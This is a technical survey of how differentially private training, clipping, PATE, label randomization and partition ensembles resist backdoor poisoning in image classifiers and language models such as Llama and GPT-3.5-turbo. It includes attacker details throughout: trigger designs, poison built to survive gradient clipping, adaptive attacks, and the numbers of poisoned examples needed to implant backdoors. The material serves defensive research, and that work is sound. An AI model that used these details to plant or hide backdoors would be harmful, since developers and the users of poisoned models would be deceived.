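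Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker simulates the victim's adversarial training and then makes faint changes to correctly labeled images. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against L∞ training. This is weak evidence of safety, because the same kind of attack reached only 48.7% against ordinary training, and they did not report a test against the combined method. An attacker who expects L∞ training could use a bold patch instead. Poisoning more images helps the attacker against the combined method. In the journal version, the checkerboard backdoor partly survived that method when 5% or 10% of the training images were poisoned.

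## Does differentially private training stop a model learning a trigger?

Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the weights, whereas augmentation and adversarial training change the examples themselves. The limit is meant to keep individual records private, but it also applies to poisoned examples, so it should make backdoors harder to plant. In experiments it usually does when there are few poisoned examples, but much less so when there are many.

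A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, adding one training example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

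### One private update

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each update has six steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example separately.
3. Multiply each gradient by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that none is longer than the clipping norm C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC, to every coordinate of the sum.
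6. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weights.

Ordinary SGD omits steps 3 and 5. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.

A made-up model has one weight for the real task and one for the trigger. A batch holds nine clean examples, each with a gradient of 0.8 on the task weight, and one poisoned example with a gradient of 10 on the trigger weight. Clipping with C = 1 leaves the clean gradients unchanged and cuts the poisoned one to 1. The last row of the table shows a batch with five clean and five poisoned examples.

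| Batch of ten | Average gradient, task weight | Average gradient, trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned, no clipping | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| One poisoned, clipped | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Five poisoned, clipped | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Without clipping, the single poisoned example outweighs the nine clean ones. Clipping removes the extra influence a mislabeled example gets from its high loss, so it can limit the poison's effect without any noise. If σ is 1, the noise on each average has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the clipped poison's contribution but much smaller than the task's.

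Neither step does much against five poisoned examples, because their gradients all point the same way. Repeating one poisoned example has a similar effect. If it appears in each of 100 batches and its gradient stays the same, its contributions add up to 10. The noise is independent each time and partly cancels, so it adds up to only about 1.

### How poisoned gradients differ

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured the gradients that poisoned images produce during training. They trained a small network on clean Fashion-MNIST images, then continued training with added poisoned images equal to 1% of the training set. Each poisoned image had a white square in one corner and the label "coat". In the first epochs, the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones and pointed partly in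 the opposite direction. After 20 epochs, the difference in size had mostly disappeared and the two kinds of gradient were nearly at right angles. Gradient clipping can therefore restrain this kind of backdoor mainly while the network is first learning it.

The researchers proposed "gradient shaping", which means any method that reduces these differences in size and direction. They used DP-SGD as an example. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied differential privacy as a defense for text classifiers in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*.

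However, Hong and colleagues did not run DP-SGD on the white-square backdoor. Their closest test was a targeted poisoning attack that used correctly labeled examples and no trigger. On a set of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success rate with a single poisoned example from 46.6% to 9.3%. When the attacker could add more examples, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clipping norm, though the tightest clipping raised the average number of examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4.

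Adding enough noise reduced the larger attack's success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients shrink as the model learns. Late in training, the noise can outweigh the useful signal.

### Poison designed for clipping

The clearest evidence that clipping hinders an ordinary backdoor comes from a study of privacy. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained hundreds of classifiers, some with poisoned examples and some without. They measured how reliably the loss on triggered inputs distinguished the poisoned models from the clean ones, and converted the result into a lower bound on ε. A high bound means that the poisoned models were easy to distinguish.

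The experiment used T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, with a white square as the trigger. The backdoor had almost no measurable effect under clipping with no noise. The bound was at most 0.11, compared with a maximum of 4.54 that 500 trials could establish.

They then designed poison to withstand clipping, which limits a gradient's length without changing its direction. They used an artificial image that lies in the direction where the clean data vary least, and added up to eight copies to the training data. Clean gradients vary little in that direction, so even a short poisoned gradient stands out. Flynn and colleagues' most effective triggers lie in such directions for a related reason.

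With no noise and the same starting weights in every run, the new poison reached the maximum of 4.54. With ordinary random starting weights, it reached 0.79 at a clipping norm of 2 and 0.10 at a norm of 0.5. Adding enough noise for an ε of 4 at a norm of 2 lowered the result from 0.79 to 0.54, a smaller reduction than tighter clipping gave. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% at every setting.

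These bounds show whether a test can detect the poison, not whether the attack succeeds. A backdoor could clearly affect the loss but change few predictions. Still, the result shows that an attacker who knows about clipping can recover much of the effect that clipping removes.

### Is privacy the cause?

If clipping explains the protection, a differentially private method without clipping might not protect at all. Jagielski and Oprea (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested one such method, objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss of a logistic regression. They trained the model to tell threes from fives in MNIST after inserting five mislabeled copies of a test image that the attacker wanted misclassified. Like Hong and colleagues, they used no trigger.

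The vulnerability score compares the loss on the attacked image with its loss under clean, non-private training. A score of 0 means the defense has undone the attack, and 1 means it is no better than ordinary training. The median score rose from 9.2 at ε = 2 to 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the outcome worse.

The score counts all the harm to the attacked image, including harm that the privacy noise would have done without any poison. Jagielski and Oprea defend this by arguing that a misclassified image is misclassified whatever the reason. They also found that the images easiest to attack were the ones that private training most often got wrong. Their result is good evidence that a privacy guarantee does not by itself make a model safer than a non-private one, but weaker evidence that privacy makes the poison more influential.

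Jagielski and Oprea's evidence for clipping is also modest. SGD with clipping and no noise beat plain SGD in 45% to 60% of cases at the three better clipping norms, with only 20 attacked images. At the tightest norm, the median score was 5.7, much worse than with no defense. They acknowledge that two earlier studies, one of federated learning and one of larger networks, found benefits from privacy that clipping alone does not obviously explain.

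### A patch on CIFAR-10

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) ran the most detailed test on an actual trigger in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new classification head on CIFAR-10. The attacker put a 4 by 4 patch on half the images of one class, about 2,500 images, and relabeled them as another class. The researchers used no data augmentation because it would have weakened the attacks. Ordinary training gave 91.24% clean accuracy and 98.1% attack success.

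With the clipping norm fixed at 1.2, more noise lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. The tradeoff depended on the optimizer. Plain SGD resisted the backdoor better than RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts its step size, but reduced accuracy slightly more.

Changing the clipping norm had less regular effects. At a fixed noise multiplier of 5.6, accuracy and attack success each rose and fell as the norm changed. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and a small clipping norm, the network mostly failed to learn the real task but still responded to the trigger. Razmi and colleagues speculate that such a network can barely learn ordinary images and instead retains the trigger's repetitive, striking pattern.

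The way DP-SGD scales its updates could explain this. When nearly every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, which in plain SGD has the same effect as halving the learning rate. A small C and a low learning rate together therefore leave a network barely trained, and image networks often learn the trigger first. RMSProp rescales its steps to the size of recent gradients, which would explain why it did not show the same pattern.

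The loss curves only partly support this account. With no limit on ε, the loss on poisoned images fell below the loss on clean ones in the early epochs. At ε = 1, the loss on poisoned images was the higher of the two, and the network resisted the poison early in training. Razmi and colleagues therefore suggest stopping private training early. Noise may make early stopping more useful against backdoors than it is in ordinary training, but they did not test the two together.

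### Voting teachers and scrambled labels

Razmi and colleagues also tested PATE, a private training method that does not alter gradients. It splits the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on labels for a set of public images. A "student" model then trains on those images with the winning labels. Noise added to the votes hides the influence of any one private record, and a threshold can discard images on which too few teachers agree.

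In the main setup, each of the 200 teachers trained on a separate 200 of the 40,000 images. About ten of each teacher's images would carry the patch, too few for every teacher to learn the backdoor reliably. The public images also included patched ones, but the threshold excluded these from the student's training data when the teachers disagreed about them.

Against the strong attack, PATE worked best with the noise turned off, which removes its privacy guarantee. Raising the voting threshold cut attack success with little loss of accuracy, while adding noise to the vote weakened the defence and lowered accuracy. The protection here came from splitting the data and requiring agreement.

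Label-only privacy hides each example's label but not its image. One such method, LP-2ST, randomly replaces labels before training. With ten classes and ε = 1, standard randomization keeps the original label only 23% of the time. To keep more of the original labels, LP-2ST first trains a model on part of the data and uses it to narrow the choice to a few likely classes. With two candidates, the original label is kept 73% of the time if it is one of them. A second method, ALIBI, adds noise to the labels and then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the originals.

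At ε = 1, LP-2ST cut the strong attack's success rate to 39%, with 78% clean accuracy. The method scrambles labels, which breaks the link between the patch and the false label. It would probably do less against correctly labeled poison, because the first model would often restore the correct label.

The researchers then weakened the attack by poisoning only 10% of the class, about 500 images, and looked for the highest clean accuracy at which attack success stayed at or below 1%.

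| Method | Clean accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 | 59 seconds |
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.0% | No limit | 220 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 | 58 seconds |

ALIBI and LP-2ST protect only the labels, so the same ε guarantees less privacy than it does in DP-SGD. Even so, DP-SGD nearly eliminated this backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by about 2.6 points. The comparison did not include a non-private network trained on the smaller dose, so it is unclear how well the weaker attack would have worked without private training.

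### Training from scratch

Pretraining is probably much of the reason accuracy fell so little, since the network already had good features and only its last layers had to learn from noisy gradients. Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and lost much more accuracy. They tested Witches' Brew, a targeted poisoning attack that uses no trigger, so their results don't measure backdoor success rates.

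| Noise level | Success, ordinary attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The lower noise level reduced accuracy only slightly but gave little protection. The higher one stopped nearly all attacks by attackers unaware of the defense, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded 40% of the time, and accuracy fell by more than ten points. In the same experiments, MaxUp gave better protection with a smaller loss of accuracy.

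In their 2021 version, Borgnia and colleagues list attack success rates of 86.25% for DP-SGD and 5% for four-way mixup. The DP-SGD figure matches the earlier result for an adaptive attacker, while the mixup figure is for an ordinary attacker, so the comparison probably makes DP-SGD look worse than it was.

### Fine-tuning language models

In a recent test on a language model, the answer depended strongly on the number of poisoned examples. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion weights, to classify 67,349 short texts from movie reviews. They trained a small set of added weights and a classification layer. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random position in some texts and gave those texts the target label. Each reported result is an average over five runs.

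| Poisoned texts | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

When 67 training texts were poisoned, DP-SGD with the looser privacy budget nearly eliminated a backdoor that otherwise worked almost every time. It lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points; a model trained without poison or differential privacy scored 95.8%. With 3,367 poisoned texts, DP-SGD at the same budget gave essentially no protection.

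Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise can suppress 67 poisoned texts because they are outliers, whereas 3,367 form a group with similar gradients. Limiting each text's influence does not stop the model from learning the trigger from the group. This pattern also follows from the mathematics of group privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses that mathematics to derive robustness guarantees for models trained with DP-SGD.

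Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 reduced attack success by less than five points at every dose, but lowered clean accuracy by at least four points. This suggests that the extra noise added little protection against the trigger. Clipping may have provided most of the protection, although the experiment did not include clipping without noise. With 67 poisoned texts, the private model at ε = 1 misclassified about 10% of ordinary texts but assigned only 2% of triggered texts to the target class, so it probably favored the other class. That bias may also explain part of the fall in attack success at this budget.

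Differentially private training can reduce performance much more when fine-tuning has to teach the model something new. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 cut the success of a data-stealing attack to zero but erased more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The attacker in that study supplied the code that runs the model, and such code could disable the privacy steps.

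Federated learning has a similar weakness, since each client does its own training. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) finds that malicious clients who skip DP-SGD achieve close to 100% attack success when the server has no other defense, and that those who follow it do substantially worse.

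## What can differential privacy prove about backdoors?

Differential privacy limits how much a given number of poisoned examples can raise the probability of a successful attack. This bound follows from the definition of differential privacy and holds for every trigger and every way of designing the poisoned examples. Experiments with DP-SGD, by contrast, measure its resistance only to the attacks that researchers have tried, and a new attack could do better. The bound is informative when there are few poisoned examples and the privacy budget is small, but it rules out almost nothing at the numbers of poisoned examples and privacy budgets used in most experiments.

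### From one example to k

When δ = 0, changing one training example can multiply the probability that a private training procedure A produces a model in any set S by at most e^ε. Suppose an attacker changes k examples. Making the changes one at a time gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, ..., Dₖ, each differing from the previous one in a single example. Applying the limit at every step gives

Pr[A(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] ≤ ... ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S]

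This property is known as group privacy. To apply it to a backdoor, take one triggered test input and let S be the set of models that give it the attacker's target label. Then

probability of success with poison ≤ e^(kε) × probability of success without poison

The probabilities here come from the randomness of training. Averaging over many triggered inputs gives the same bound for the expected attack success rate.

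Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the target label to 1% of triggered inputs. With five poisoned examples and ε = 0.1, the expected success rate is at most e^0.5 × 1%, or about 1.6%. With ε = 1, the bound is 148%, which rules nothing out because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The table shows how many poisoned examples the bound can cover when the clean model's rate is 1%.

| ε | Most poisoned examples with a bound below 10% | Most poisoned examples with a bound below 100% |
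|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to backdoor their language models. For that many documents, the bound gives no guarantee once ε exceeds about 0.018. Waheed and colleagues tested two privacy budgets, and the stricter one, ε = 1, is more than 50 times that threshold.

Some versions of the definition compare datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one example. Under these versions, altering an existing image counts as two changes, which halves the numbers in the table.

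### What δ adds

When δ is above zero, each step in the chain adds a further δ, and the later steps multiply what the earlier ones added. If p is the probability of success without poison, the bound becomes

e^(kε) × p + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Textbook versions often use the simpler but looser term k × e^(kε) × δ. Vadhan (2017) notes in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k.

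A typical δ is 0.00001. With five poisoned examples and ε = 0.1, δ adds 0.006 percentage points to the bound. With 250 poisoned examples and ε = 0.01, the first term is 12.2% and δ adds another 1.1 points. In both cases, ε and the number of poisoned examples affect the bound much more than δ does.

### The attacker's expected cost

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended this reasoning to any goal an attacker might have. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure, but not the random noise that the procedure will draw. A cost function measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, and J is its expected value. If the cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

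J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data)

For a backdoor, let the cost be 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds. J is then the probability of failure, and the theorem gives a lower bound on it. With five poisoned examples, ε = 1 and a 99% chance of failure after training on clean data, the attack must fail at least 0.7% of the time. If the cost is never positive, such as −1 for a success, the factor is e^(kε), which gives the earlier bound on attack success.

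The theorem also shows that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) × ln τ examples to reduce a non-negative attack loss to 1/τ of its original value. At ε = 0.1, a tenfold reduction requires changing at least 24 examples.

If δ is above zero and the cost lies between 0 and c, the bound becomes

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × (J(clean data) + b) − b, where b = cδ / (e^ε − 1)

or zero if that is larger. With δ = 0, the floor never quite reaches zero, so no attacker can be certain of success. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, the floor in the backdoor example reaches zero at 13 poisoned examples.

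Ma and colleagues tested their own attacks, which used no triggers, on private linear models. One attack lowered the error on its chosen target by changing 100 of 1,598 records about red wines, with ε = 1. The attacks became more effective as they changed more records, but in every experiment the quantity the attack tried to minimize stayed above the theoretical lower bound. They suggest that the bound may be loose because it doesn't account for how the model learns, or that their attacks may have been too weak. A gap was almost inevitable in the wine experiment, because with 100 changes and ε = 1 the bound allows that quantity to fall by a factor of about 10⁴³.

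Razmi and colleagues also call the bound loose, and note that Ma and colleagues did not test it on DP-SGD or backdoors. A loose bound does not show that an attack will succeed. It describes the worst case, in which every poisoned example shifts the probabilities as far as the definition permits, always in the attacker's favor. Real poisoned examples may do much less. In the experiment by Waheed and colleagues, 67 poisoned texts at ε = 8 gave an attack success rate of 3.6%, whereas a bound starting from 1% would be 1% multiplied by e^536.

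### Averaging images before adding noise

DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, but a developer can also make the training data private before training. Borgnia and colleagues analyzed a version of mixup that does this. It draws m different images at random, averages them with equal weights, and adds Laplace noise with scale σ. It repeats this T times to produce a new dataset. Any model trained only on this dataset has the same privacy guarantee as the dataset.

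The proof assumes that the absolute pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. Replacing one image then changes an average of m images by at most 1/m. With Laplace noise, a change of that size alters the probability density of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/(mσ)). The bound on ε for each released image is therefore 1/(mσ), compared with 1/σ without averaging. For T released images, the total ε is at most T/(mσ).

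A sharper version of the theorem also uses the fact that any one image enters a given average with probability only m/n, where n is the size of the dataset:

ε = T × ln(1 + (m/n) × (e^(1/(mσ)) − 1))

The benefit looks smaller when this formula is applied to a whole dataset. Suppose n and T are both 50,000 and σ = 1. Averaging four images gives a total ε of 1.14, compared with 1.72 for drawing one image at a time. But adding noise once to each original image gives ε = 1, because each original affects only one released image. When T equals n, the formula never gives a smaller ε than this simpler method. The claim of an m-fold gain over ordinary noise therefore applies to a single released image, not to a full training set the same size as the original.

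The theorem requires Laplace noise, so mixup without noise has no guarantee. It also requires a fixed number of released images, so drawing new mixtures in every epoch would weaken the guarantee. It does not cover CutMix or MaxUp, where the evidence is only experimental.

The noise in the experiments was also far too weak for a useful guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if each runs from 0 to 1, the differences between two images can add up to 3,072. Adding noise of scale 16/255 once to each image then gives an ε of up to about 49,000, and the bound guarantees nothing, even against one poisoned example. Yet MaxUp with this much noise stopped the adaptive version of Witches' Brew. Borgnia and colleagues report that their theorem predicted the success of mixup with noise surprisingly well, so it may help a developer compare settings even though it cannot certify any of them.

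### Tampering with training and test data

The bounds so far compare how models trained with and without poisoned data behave on the same triggered input. They do not show that a clean model would ignore the trigger, and some patches fool networks trained on clean data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a certificate that covers changes to both the training data and the test input.

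The certificate applies to one prediction at a time. It guarantees that the predicted class stays the same even if an attacker adds or removes up to R training examples and changes the test image by up to a set distance. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

To make a prediction, the method trains many models with DP-SGD, adds Gaussian noise to the test image and chooses the models' most common answer. Voting helps because an attacker has to change the answer in a majority of training runs. If 1% of runs give the wrong answer on clean data, ordinary group privacy protects the majority as long as e^(kε) × 1% is below 50%, where k is the number of poisoned examples. This covers up to 39 poisoned examples at ε = 0.1, or three at ε = 1.

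The paper improves on this by using more than one pair of ε and δ. The same training procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a smaller ε requiring a larger δ. The full curve, δ(ε), is called a privacy profile. Rearranging the definition shows that a class with probability p before tampering keeps a probability of at least e^(−ε) × (p − δ(ε)). The method chooses the value of ε that gives the highest floor. If p₁ is the probability of the winning class and p₂ that of the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

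max over ε of [e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε))] + max over ε of [e^(−ε) × (1 − p₂ − δ(ε))] > 1

The first term is a lower bound on the winner's probability after tampering, and the second is a lower bound on the probability that the runner-up is not chosen. If the two bounds add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. The method also separately checks each possible split of the R changes into additions and removals, which gives a tighter result.

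The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The noise multiplier was 3, the clipping norm 1 and the batch size 128. The main results come from eight epochs of training, and the certificates weaken with more epochs.

The paper plots certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certificate, against R. It shows an improvement over an earlier way of analyzing DP-SGD, but gives the accuracies as curves, not as a list of values. Its approximation for DP-SGD noise allows a rough estimate of how much poison the CIFAR-10 certificate can cover without test-time tampering:

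| Runs that classify the image correctly | Poisoned examples covered |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 47 |
| 90% | About 26 |

With a single pair of ε and δ, group privacy would cover only about 25 examples in the 99% case. The privacy profile nearly doubles that to 47, which is still less than 0.1% of the training set. According to the paper, the guarantee may also reduce clean accuracy.

The protection against changes to the test image is also narrow. One MNIST experiment allowed a distance of 0.2, which would alter each pixel by less than 2 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of 1, so even a one-pixel trigger can fall outside the certificate. For a visible patch, a developer would have to rely on the training part of the certificate and assume that the patch does not fool a clean model.

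The paper also corrects a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues. Their proof applied the limit for one poisoned example's effect on the gradient to r poisoned examples, whose combined effect can be r times as large.

### Training on separate partitions

Another kind of certificate needs no privacy noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into partitions, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Each example belongs to only one partition, so adding or removing one example can change at most one vote.

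Suppose 80 of 100 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 15 for "speed limit". Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 65 by at most two, so the prediction survives any 32 additions or removals. In general, the number is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) proves a general version of this theorem. The proof requires deterministic training, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same classifier.

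*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* relates differential privacy to training classifiers on separate partitions of the data. If a developer picks one of N such classifiers at random, R poisoned examples can change the probability of any answer by at most R/N. With 1,000 partitions, 250 poisoned examples can raise a 1% chance of the attacker's answer to at most 26%, still short of a majority. This bound grows in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, while the group privacy bound grows exponentially.

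The drawback is that each classifier trains on much less data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. To withstand more than 500 insertions, the winning class must lead by more than 1,000 votes, which requires more than 1,000 classifiers. Split among that many, MNIST's 60,000 training images give each classifier fewer than 60 on average. That can be enough to recognize digits but is far too few for most photographs.

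The 2026 paper compares its DP-SGD certificate with one from splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 partitions and training a classifier on each. Even a unanimous vote of the 100 classifiers can withstand at most 50 changes, about the same as the estimate for DP-SGD. Each classifier trains on about 500 images without privacy noise, while each DP-SGD model trains on all 50,000 with noise. DP-SGD also requires many complete training runs to estimate the vote.

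*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs at least n clean examples, the amount of poison any method can withstand is roughly proportional to the size of the training set divided by n. If so, partitioning is close to optimal when it uses the most data-efficient learning method, and there may be limited room for further improvement.

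Partition certificates must also assume that the trigger does not work on a clean model, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a variant for false labels in which every classifier can learn features from all the training images. This variant assumes that the images are trustworthy, so it does not cover an attacker who adds a trigger to them.

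Researchers are also developing certificates for training without partitions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning and differential privacy within one framework. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for standard training. Mixed-integer programming generally needs much more computation as the problem grows, so these certificates are more practical for small models than for large networks.

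## Do learning rate and optimizer change how many poisoned examples are needed?

Raising the learning rate makes each poisoned example contribute more to the backdoor, but it also enlarges the updates from clean examples, which can overwrite the backdoor. In experiments, a higher rate helped the attacker in one setting and hurt the attacker in another, mainly because the settings differed in whose updates were enlarged.

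### One step size or two

A made-up model with a single weight shows both effects. Let w be 0 when the network ignores the trigger and 1 when it has learned the backdoor completely. At each update, poisoned examples pull w toward 1 and clean examples pull it back toward 0:

new w = w + 0.1 × poisoned rate × (1 − w) − 0.1 × clean rate × w

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, but they train many of the same weights, so they can disturb the backdoor. Starting from 0, the weight after 1,000 updates is:

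| Rate for poisoned examples | Rate for clean examples | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Raising both rates sixteenfold makes the backdoor much stronger, because at the lower rate training ends long before the weight settles. Raising both another tenfold changes almost nothing, because the two pulls on the weight grow together. But if only the clean rate rises tenfold, the weight falls back to 0.09.

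The first three rows describe a developer who trains on one tampered dataset, because the same learning rate applies to every example. The last row requires training on clean and poisoned data separately, as in federated learning.

### Fine-tuning language models at a fixed rate

Souly and colleagues used the same learning rate for all examples in each run. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment described earlier, the model needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% attack success at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest. The researchers trained in batches of one and set the rate through a multiplier that ranged from 1 to 16. OpenAI does not publish how its service converts this multiplier into a learning rate, so only the ratio between settings is meaningful.

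Raising the learning rate sixteenfold, from the lowest setting to the highest, reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. If attack success depended only on the learning rate times the number of poisoned examples, about 6 would have been enough at the highest setting. The actual reduction was a factor of 4.5, which is close to the square root of 16. This is too little evidence for a general rule, especially since the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten.

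Clean examples seem to have done little to overwrite this backdoor. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the one-weight model, this corresponds to clean examples pulling the weight only very weakly back toward 0, so larger steps on clean data would do little to weaken the backdoor.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, also needed more poisoned examples to learn a backdoor when the learning rate was lower. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They held the learning rate constant within each run and varied it between runs. With enough poisoned examples, the backdoor could reach a high success rate at a range of learning rates.

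A test on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, found no clear difference between learning rates in how many poisoned examples were needed. The researchers resumed training from three points in the model's original run, using the learning rate from each point, and trained it on batches of only poisoned texts. Attack success became high after about the same number of batches each time, though it fluctuated more at the largest rate. Each batch held 1,024 texts, so this test would miss the difference between needing 20 poisoned texts and needing 90.

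Lowering the learning rate is also an imperfect defense because the model then learns the real task more slowly. In Zhu and colleagues' moderate-fitting experiments, the lowest rates reduced clean accuracy as well as attack success.

### Learning time in a convolutional network

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives a more precise account of training with one learning rate. It studies a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. Each image consists of separate patches, and one patch contains one of K equally common real features. The attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label.

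Let g be the response of one of the network's filters to the trigger. While g is small, the gradient is proportional to g², so learning starts slowly and accelerates:

increase in g per update ≈ η × r × s² × g²

Here η is the learning rate, r is the poisoning rate and s is the trigger's strength, measured as the length of its vector of pixel values. The initial response is about σs, where σ is the size of the random starting weights. Solving for the number of updates until g reaches 1 gives

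updates to learn the trigger ≈ 1 / (η × r × σ × s³)

The same reasoning for a real feature of strength f, which appears in a share 1/K of the images, gives

updates to learn the features ≈ K / (η × σ × f³)

The network learns the trigger before the features when r × K × (s/f)³ is greater than 1. With ten features and a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger has to be at least 2.2 times as strong as a feature. At a rate of 0.1%, it has to be 4.6 times as strong. (The formal theorem sets a somewhat stricter condition, with the square of the trigger's strength in place of the cube.)

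These formulas also imply that an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger about 4.6 times as strong for the model to learn it in the same time. In the models Seddik and Seddik compared, the corresponding increase in strength was tenfold with fixed features and about threefold with a learned feature.

The learning rate cancels when one learning time is divided by the other, so in this model a higher learning rate speeds up the trigger and the real features equally and does not change which is learned first. Li and Liu do not discuss this consequence. The learning rate still matters if training stops after a fixed number of updates, because the poisoning rate needed to learn the trigger in time is then inversely proportional to the learning rate. That would predict a sixteenfold reduction in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, much more than the 4.5-fold reduction that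 Souly and colleagues found.

The theory leaves out several things that could explain the gap. It assumes that every update uses the whole training set, so there is no randomness from small batches. It also assumes that the trigger shares nothing with the real features, so clean images can never overwrite it.

In Li and Liu's experiments on handwritten digits, the effects went in the direction the formulas predict but were smaller. With 10,000 training images, attack success stayed above 95% after 18 epochs when 2% of the images were poisoned and after 9 epochs when 10% were. The formula predicts a fivefold reduction. They also trained on 4,000 images with 5% poisoned, which gives the same 200 poisoned images as 2% of 10,000. The smaller set took 26 epochs, but its epochs are shorter, so the larger set needed about 1.7 times as many updates, compared with the 2.5 times the formula predicts.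 Neither experiment varied the learning rate.

### Larger steps by honest clients

In federated learning, attackers and honest participants can train at different rates. Lachnit and Karame model one round in which a share α of the clients is malicious:

new weights = old weights − (1 − α) × honest rate × honest gradient − α × malicious rate × malicious gradient

If the malicious and honest clients' gradients are equal in size and point in opposite directions, the attacker wins when α × malicious learning rate is larger than (1 − α) × honest learning rate, where α is the fraction of clients that are malicious. With 10% malicious clients, the attacker's learning rate must be more than nine times the honest rate. It must exceed 0.45 when honest clients use 0.05, and 4.5 when they use 0.5. A learning rate above 4.5 is likely to ruin the model.

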